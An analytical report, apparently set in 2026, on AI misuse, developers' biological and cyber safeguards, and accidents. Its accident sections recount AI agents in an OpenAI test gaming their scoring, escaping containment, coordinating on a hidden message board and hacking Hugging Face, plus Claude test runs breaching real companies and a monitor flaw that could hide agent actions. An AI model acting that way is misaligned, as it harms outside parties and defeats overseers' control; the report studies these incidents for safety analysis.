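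The doctor's family and lawyer deny the allegations. The lawyer told The Indian Express (*From invisible life to national probe*) that an unknown person had lured the doctor into what seemed to be an ordinary business. The lawyer also said that nobody had instructed the doctor to extract ricin and that the police had not found any in his possession.

Even if the prosecutors are right, the case is weak evidence about AI, because human handlers could have provided the encouragement and instructions that people fear a chatbot might provide. Ricin also isn't contagious, so the alleged plot was far from the worst case developers fear.

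### What other companies have found

Google can see more of an attack than Anthropic can because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. For its September 2026 findings, Google drew on Mandiant's investigations and on misuse of its own model, Gemini. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes one campaign in which several AI agents could compromise thousands of credentials within six hours. But human attackers were still involved and were still testing many of their AI techniques.

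By November, Google had found its first case of an AI system turning a published security fix into a working attack with no human involved, according to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*, a Hong Kong news story. The case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. It goes beyond Anthropic's cases, in which people still supervised, but it concerns only one stage of an attack. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

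Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of a method that GTG-20006 used in the Russian case to reach people through hotel Wi-Fi. This account provides some indirect support for Anthropic's description of the intrusions, but it can't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

OpenAI's latest findings, from October 2026, are about propaganda. Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. An Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented bylines. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign its second-highest impact rating, a level none of its earlier cases had reached, because politicians in several countries had probably commented on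 the campaign's claims.

OpenAI also found that the Russian operators had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. Threat reports rely heavily on what people type into a chatbot, and paid operators have reasons to exaggerate there, so the claim about car chargers may also be exaggerated.

### What would have happened without AI

Anthropic tries to judge uplift in its cyber cases by how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. But it has no comparison group like the one in Active Site's laboratory trial, so nobody knows what GTG-20006 would have stolen in 2026 without AI. Midnight Blizzard carried out the SolarWinds operation without models like Anthropic's, and ShinyHunters were stealing data on a large scale before they had AI agents.

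There is stronger evidence that AI speeds up attacks than that it changes their outcomes. Investigators can see that an intrusion took three hours and that the operator didn't understand the network, and they can reasonably infer that the operator could not have done it that quickly without AI. It is harder to show that AI caused a given theft, since another criminal might have used the same stolen password the following week.

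The companies also have an interest in how the cases look, because catching spies makes a developer appear both powerful and responsible. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the September cases, two days after one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety. But some of the details are embarrassing. A company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to disclose that Claude had written much of the code the covert platform used to send forbidden biology questions to less strict models.

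That detail also shows how much one developer can miss, because Anthropic could not see the answers to questions the platform sent elsewhere. Developers can see even less when attackers run open-weight models themselves. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that Google found a Chinese espionage group installing open models in its victims' cloud systems, where the victims pay for the computing and no AI company monitors the requests.

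## Safeguards and the developers' own risk ratings

Anthropic thinks some of its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, yet it rates the risk from them as low. For example, *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic concluded the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training. Anthropic still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

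Anthropic's risk ratings describe the harm it still expects after accounting for its safeguards and for how few people would attempt an attack, unlike thresholds, which describe what a model could do for an attacker who had its full help.

This helps explain an odd pair of ratings in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Claude Opus 4.6 had possibly crossed CB-1, and Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons higher, as low with substantial uncertainty, even though the model had not crossed the threshold for them. A novel weapon could do far more damage, and Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail how AI would help anyone make one. The only precaution it listed was to keep monitoring what its models could do.

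### Layers of protection

Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't rely on refusals alone for its more capable models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. According to Anthropic, many widely known jailbreaks work on most of today's AI models unless those models have other protections.

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers to block dangerous requests. Because attackers are so rare, even an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people. If one biology question in a million came from an attacker, and the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless question in a thousand, it would block about a thousand harmless questions for every dangerous one. Anthropic has since asked experts which requests Claude Fable 5's biology classifier should allow, and retrained it. The company reports that the new version blocks far fewer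 harmless requests and still generally catches harmful ones.

Some biologists need the answers that a classifier blocks, so Anthropic exempts people it has vetted. In February, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users were also exempt. Anthropic also offers models without the classifiers on the US government's classified networks. Every exemption is a possible weak point. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations rather than everyone who works there.

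Anthropic also pays outside hackers to look for weaknesses. It offers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole range of forbidden biology questions, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. They may not be the best people for the job, since Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that testing by Britain's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods.

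None of these safeguards would prevent misuse of a stolen model, because the thief could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic believes its security would stop most thieves, but does not claim it would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. The safeguards are therefore much more effective against a lone amateur than against a government weapons programme.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its parameters, by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. AI researchers call this distillation. The copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes only one case of misuse of the company's strongest models, and that case was illicit distillation.

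In October 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards that included slower, more thorough checks of conversations after they had taken place. By February 2026, it had made these checks a lower priority because it hadn't found them useful enough to act on.

### The argument from sustained help

Anthropic begins its case for its February rating by saying that it expects a non-expert would need a model's help for weeks or months. That person would need a jailbreak that keeps working for that long, works for almost any relevant question, and doesn't make the answers much worse.

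Anthropic then argues that such jailbreaks are rare. It knew of no public ones since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Its paid hackers and other testers had found some, but most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It also thought attackers were unlikely to get a jailbreak in other ways, such as buying one on the black market. The seller would have to hide it from Anthropic and give up the bounty, and the purchase might expose the buyer.

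This argument depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker needs help over a long period. In 2025 Anthropic expected strong public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a six-month project, that could still mean 18 to 36 days, enough time for dozens of questions. The days without a jailbreak would protect people only if the attacker couldn't know in advance what to ask. That is probably true of a beginner, whose experiments go wrong in unexpected ways, but less true of someone who already knows what they lack. Anthropic knew of no days when such jailbreaks were available in the six months or more before the report.

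Mowshowitz makes the related objection that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two things, in which case a single conversation could be enough.

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block short harmful conversations too, but the company concedes that it would be less sure of its safeguards if such conversations turned out to help attackers a lot. It also took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found. The firms it pays to search criminal forums had found no jailbreaks there, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether there were none to find or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

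The lack of known public jailbreaks is still evidence that the classifiers are hard to bypass, but it is reassuring only if the classifiers are running.

### Eleven months without classifiers

AI companies pay people to rate and test their models' answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers checked nothing on the human-feedback platforms used for this work. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

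A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It also kept the conversations out of Anthropic's review systems, which made the mistake hard to notice. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic writes that many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an amateur attacker. The largest exemption Anthropic had deliberately given a company covered a fifth as many people.

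The February argument allows for brief lapses, but this one lasted eleven months, longer than the weeks or months of help Anthropic thinks an amateur would need. Anthropic points out that the conversations were mostly short, but people averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, and someone could have had many short conversations.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed on the platforms during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

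| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were about subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world danger. That is probably right, if only because so few people want to make such weapons.

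But the review was weakest for red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. Red-teamers test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it, and Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job doing this. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

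Anthropic corrected its February risk rating for known weapons from very low to low, because it had not considered the feedback platforms in that report. It also said the discovery made similar problems seem more likely. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. If somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would suspect they had found a route where no classifier was running.

METR's outside review, published in May, could not have caught the mistake because it covered only the February report's section on automated research (METR, 2026). According to The Next Web, no other developer has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is more careless than other developers or just more open about its mistakes.

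### What the ratings measure

Anthropic considers each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk its own models add to that from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the risk that would exist if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic thought its rating for known weapons was correct in both senses.

The distinction between marginal and absolute risk matters most when several companies offer equally dangerous models. Suppose five companies each sell a model without safeguards that would help the same terrorist. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist can use another. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though together they have created a serious danger. A company that has to report absolute risk can't use this excuse, because it must assume that everyone else behaves as it does.

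Neither figure measures the actual danger. Other developers have different models and may have weaker safeguards, and some publish open-weight models, which lack most of these layers. An attacker can choose whichever useful model is easiest to misuse, so a low rating from one careful company does not imply that an AI-assisted attack is unlikely.

The risk ratings are also vague, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic strictly defines "very low", "low" or "medium". But by his account the August report gives numbers for novel weapons. Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that each well-resourced attacker makes an attempt, and a 1–10% chance that each attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. Once such a weapon exists, Anthropic estimates a 5–20% chance per decade that it is released, deliberately or by accident.

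Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. About ten attackers would give the overall range Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. He thinks these estimates are too low, partly because Anthropic itself believes some states probably have secret programmes already, and partly because pathogens have leaked from laboratories before.

Even if Anthropic is right that the risk is low, preventing it can be worth a great deal of money. Anthropic's range tops out at a probability of about 0.2% a year. COVID-19 cost $13.8 trillion in lost output, so a 0.2% annual chance of another such pandemic is an expected loss of about $28 billion a year. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage.

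Ratings can also change without much new evidence about the models. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the report with internal records. The model's review described senior people arguing on both sides and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair but still published the report.

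### Restricted release

To reduce the risk of cyber attack, developers have also restricted who can use a model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared people could use the model to find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

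Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. The Next Web reports that the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Finding flaws only helps once someone has written the fixes and users have installed them.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. The version it began releasing in September refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities.

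A head start helps more against cyber attacks than biological ones, because defenders can often repair a software flaw within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. The head start is also temporary. If Haigh of the NCSC is right that open-weight models will catch up with Astra during 2027, defenders may have only about a year to benefit from the restrictions.

Restricting a model also requires good control over who can reach it. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a digital key to its models and had used them outside their assigned work. The key gave unauthorized access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic considered this model too dangerous for the public, and learned of the access only from the outsider. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and says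 that nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data.

Withholding a model altogether avoids some of these problems. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Safety may not be the reason, as Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for the company's own work.

### Checking DNA orders

A developer's safeguards can't stop an attacker who uses another developer's model. Screening DNA orders can help no matter which model the attacker used or whether they used one at all.

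A supplier that screens DNA orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist examines the order, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. After also checking the customer, the supplier can fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

In 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that some screening programs failed to recognise. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they did not establish how many variants would have been harmful. They kept the finding confidential while they worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix. After the fix, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

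That is a large improvement, but design tools will keep getting better, so the software will need more repairs. A repair also does nothing at a supplier that doesn't install it or doesn't screen orders at all.

On January 29, 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Secretary of Commerce to write security rules for DNA synthesis. Suppliers would have to screen orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill.

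Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, sees "genuine bipartisan momentum" for screening. At the end of April, however, AIP's bill tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed one co-sponsor for the bill and no action since its introduction. In June, the heads of the AI companies were still asking Congress for a screening law.

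Britain is working on both the models and the defences outside them. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund, is meant partly to make the models safer. AISI already has a chemical and biological team, whose members include virologists, behavioural scientists and engineers, that studies how well technical safeguards work (AISI, 2026).

The UK government has also opened a vaccine factory with the drug company Moderna at Harwell and promised money for a network of biosecurity centres, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026). A vaccine factory could help against an engineered or natural disease, even if every model's safeguards had failed.

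## Accidents: harm that nobody intended

Most of the safeguards described so far assume that someone intends harm. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and OpenAI took a week to realise what they had done.

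Accidents like this have three sources: an AI system makes an error, it pursues its task competently but in ways its operators would forbid, or the organisation that runs it sets it up or supervises it badly. The Hugging Face break-in involved all three.

### Errors and forbidden shortcuts

The distinction between errors and forbidden shortcuts owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of AI systems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, were then at Google. They thought people had talked too much about superintelligence and too little about practical engineering, so most of their examples involve a robot that cleans an office.

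Some of the robot's accidents are plain errors. It may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with mopping, or bring habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. In other cases the robot does exactly what its designers reward. If they reward it only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in the way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. Researchers call this last behaviour reward hacking, because the system gets the reward without doing what the reward was for.

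The obvious way to keep the robot from breaking the vase is to penalise it for changing its surroundings, but this is hard to do well. A robot that must keep the room as it was at the start has a reason to stop people from changing it too. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

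Amodei and colleagues also suggest penalising influence, so that the robot never takes a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. They discuss a mathematical measure of influence based on how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, and show that it can give badly wrong results. For example, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for almost nothing, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

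*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the earlier paper's problems with real cases to look for difficulties that the framework doesn't adequately address. One limitation is that the definition covers only a designer and a system, and leaves out a company's managers, deadlines and night staff.

### Normal accidents

The theory of how organisations cause accidents comes mostly from older industries. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine into something nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in.

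The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island inspired Perrow. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light suggested it had closed, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make things worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to run the system harder. He thought that some technologies needed a radical redesign and that society might have to abandon others.

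*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, applies this tradition to AI. It argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, so improving a model doesn't necessarily make its use safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to explain which interactions mattered, because otherwise the theory could fit almost any disaster after the event.

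Another explanation is that accidents come more from habit than from complexity. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and come to accept the damage because those flights ended safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies.

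### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report traces the break-in to behaviour that appeared in training two months earlier. On May 8 OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which needed files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to get onto the internet. Four days later another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden access.

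On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents taking part in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another.

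The next tests launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It therefore relied on containment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but the containment had failed by July 8.

Roughly 1,200 agents found a new message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. On the morning of July 11, an agent found a way to extract private information from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 eventually took part.

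OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took some private data and four private collections of code. A large share of the agents then stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

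Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not find stolen Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored until after another internal alarm on July 19. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the same details because of the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 and told the public on July 21. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

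### What the agents were after

Hugging Face at first gave a fairly mild account of the agents' behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had traced "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do. Fortune concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking.

METR's findings from a month later contradict Fortune on this. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Many agents had written that the attack was outside their task, and some had asked themselves whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a real researcher, which it considered manipulation. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents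 did. One carried on, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found three to six agents that had considered warning a human, but none that had done so.

Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used that way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the text without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records, detect the cheating and fail them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

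OpenAI says more simply that the agents were looking for the solutions. METR has some evidence for that too. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

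OpenAI had not set up the scorer the agents expected, or any other check on how they got the hidden text, so they could have got a perfect score by submitting what they already had. The Hugging Face break-in was therefore partly the result of the agents' mistake about how the test was scored. Without that mistake, they would probably have cheated on the test quietly, without breaking into Hugging Face.

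The impossible tasks, which OpenAI's models had never solved, made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Training had taught the models some of this behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original anyway, copied it and received the reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating rose during the training runs behind the incident. This is reward hacking much as Amodei and colleagues described it, except that the models also broke into systems outside their own environment.

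But reward doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, and agents acting as recruiters pressured those that hesitated. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for it, and it believes they carried this habit over to the improvised board.

METR's account has weaknesses of its own. The researchers had only six days to review a thousand enormous records, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the model made errors and sometimes adopted the attackers' version of events, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

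### Other accidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found that Claude models had reached the internet and broken into three real organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six such runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April, and nobody noticed it for about three months.

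These cases look more like errors than the Hugging Face attack does, at least at first. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that a badly configured test let Claude reach real systems, which Claude took for part of the exercise. But the three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real, so a mistaken belief may not explain everything they did.

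| Case | Who ran the agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | About 700 agents joined an intrusion |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, with an outside partner | Claude models broke into real systems in six test runs |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Agents probed US government websites, including this one |
| Meta and Google models | An outside testing partner | Models went beyond the limits of their tests |
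| Cyber tests at AISI | AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs |

These figures can't be used to rank companies. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real organisation, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions of any kind. An evaluator that searches more thoroughly will also find more cases.

AISI has also measured such behaviour in simulation, where it can compare models under the same conditions. In September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web described these as supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. The targets were outside the models' task.

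The more than fourfold increase doesn't necessarily mean that Astra is more willing to do forbidden things. It could also complete more attacks by trying just as often and succeeding more often. The difference hardly matters to the owner of the computers, but it strongly affects what the developer should do. Training a model to respect limits would address greater willingness, while greater skill also calls for stronger containment.

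### Whether these were accidents

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was an accident in the broad sense. Grey and Segerie use the word more narrowly, for cases where developers follow reasonable safety practices and the system doesn't realise what it is doing, as when a missing hyphen caused the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft. Even if OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, the break-in is hard to fit into that definition because the agents' written reasoning suggests they realised what they were doing.

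They may not have been. OpenAI set the tasks, some of which no agent could complete, and chose to run persistent models with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI admits in hindsight that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

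The company's best defence is that this had never happened before. It calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents reinforced one another. This is close to Perrow's idea of an accident that no single failure explains, and the speed of the attack resembles what he calls tight coupling.

But Vaughan's explanation fits the weeks before the attack better. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in May, and staff saw the message board in June and let the run continue. In early July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI restarted the tests within two days. Someone on call in June might reasonably not have foreseen what followed. The restart is harder to excuse and looks closer to negligence, one of the legal terms that critics of the word "accident" prefer. Anthropic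 also failed in supervision when it ran its feedback platforms for eleven months without biological classifiers, though no harm is known to have resulted.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the run, and staff did not stop it after the alarm of June 27. A more promising change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

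A system's own aims matter even when the company was negligent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of a game, labelling the game more clearly may be enough to prevent the attack. But the Hugging Face agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, understood them and looked for ways around them. More information would not have stopped them, unless perhaps they had learned that no scorer was reading their records.

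There is also some evidence that these aims were shallow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and supporting software that its customers' versions use, and found that this could cut their tendency to break into outside systems by more than a hundredfold. A firm aim to escape would presumably have been harder to change this way. Still, these are OpenAI's own measurements on the same kind of test, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine both questions after such incidents, though METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

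Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes for its own three cases "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside partner had been involved in the tests. This is a sensible rule for any developer, since a victim can't be expected to work out which of several companies configured the test.

### Why the known accidents are all in computing

Like a criminal gang, the Hugging Face agents searched for weaknesses, shared stolen login details and took over one machine after another, but no person had chosen the victim. Hacking takes the same abilities whether or not someone has requested it, so a developer that makes a model better at hacking on request also makes it more dangerous when it hacks without being asked. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the method by deliberately setting groups of agents on a target.

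Some safeguards work against both misuse and accidents. OpenAI reports that the classifiers in its public products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, regardless of who started it. But vetting customers does not prevent an accident in which the developer is the user. Tests of dangerous abilities are hard to safeguard because they require a developer to remove the protections while asking the model to attack something.

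Nobody has publicly reported a comparable biological accident caused by an AI agent. The main reason is probably that an agent would need people's help in a laboratory to make a pathogen, and any of them might ask what was going on. An agent can carry out a cyber attack without such help, because everything it needs is on a computer.

An agent with a harmless goal also has far more reason to hack than to make a biological virus. Access to another computer can help with all sorts of ordinary tasks, such as finding a missing file or passing a test, but making a virus helps with hardly any. In cyber tests, developers give models real tools and ask them to break into software, while in biology tests they mostly ask for written answers, so an agent that exceeds its instructions in a biology test usually produces only more text.

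The lack of reports is weaker evidence in biology than in computing, though. An intrusion leaves records that investigators can match, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. If a scientist followed a model's bad advice and a germ escaped, investigators might never learn that a model was involved.

Biological accidents have happened without AI. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, reportedly because workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. An AI agent that ran laboratory equipment could add its own errors and shortcuts to lapses like that, and there would be fewer people in the building to notice a problem such as a missing filter.

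## Structural risk: competition, open models and the balance of attack and defence

OpenAI can make another Hugging Face break-in less likely by supervising its agents better. But it can't make its competitors do the same, and they may get ahead while it takes more care. That pressure gives companies a reason to test less and release sooner, which makes accidents and misuse more likely even if everyone involved would rather slow down.

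In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to finish the safety work on a new model or cut it short. The invented numbers below show each company's profit after subtracting the expected cost of accidents.

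| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A cuts safety | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies do best if both are careful. If a company trusts its competitor to be careful, it has no reason to cut safety, because it would lose more through accidents than it gained in customers. But the worst result for a company is to be careful alone and lose the market. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will cut safety, A earns 4.0 on average by being careful and 3.6 by cutting. If the chance is 50%, A earns 2.5 by being careful and 3.0 by cutting. Cutting becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds one in three. B makes the same calculation about A, so both may cut safety because the other might, and each ends up with 2 instead of 5.

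In this version, the companies could solve the problem by letting each other see what they are doing. That would not be enough if a company earned 6 rather than 4 by being the only one to cut safety, because it would then earn more by cutting safety no matter what its competitor did. The companies would then need a rule with a penalty. Neither version includes harm to the public, which the companies may never have to pay for.

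### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits the example well. The company had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it now promises this only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, when a pause would least harm its competitive position. In that month's Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its continued development passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI. Any competitor that believes it would also do useful things could make the same argument.

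OpenAI's pauses fit less well, because it stopped without any promise that others would. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, after a research model got limited access to the internet, it paused training of its most capable models until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

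METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared.

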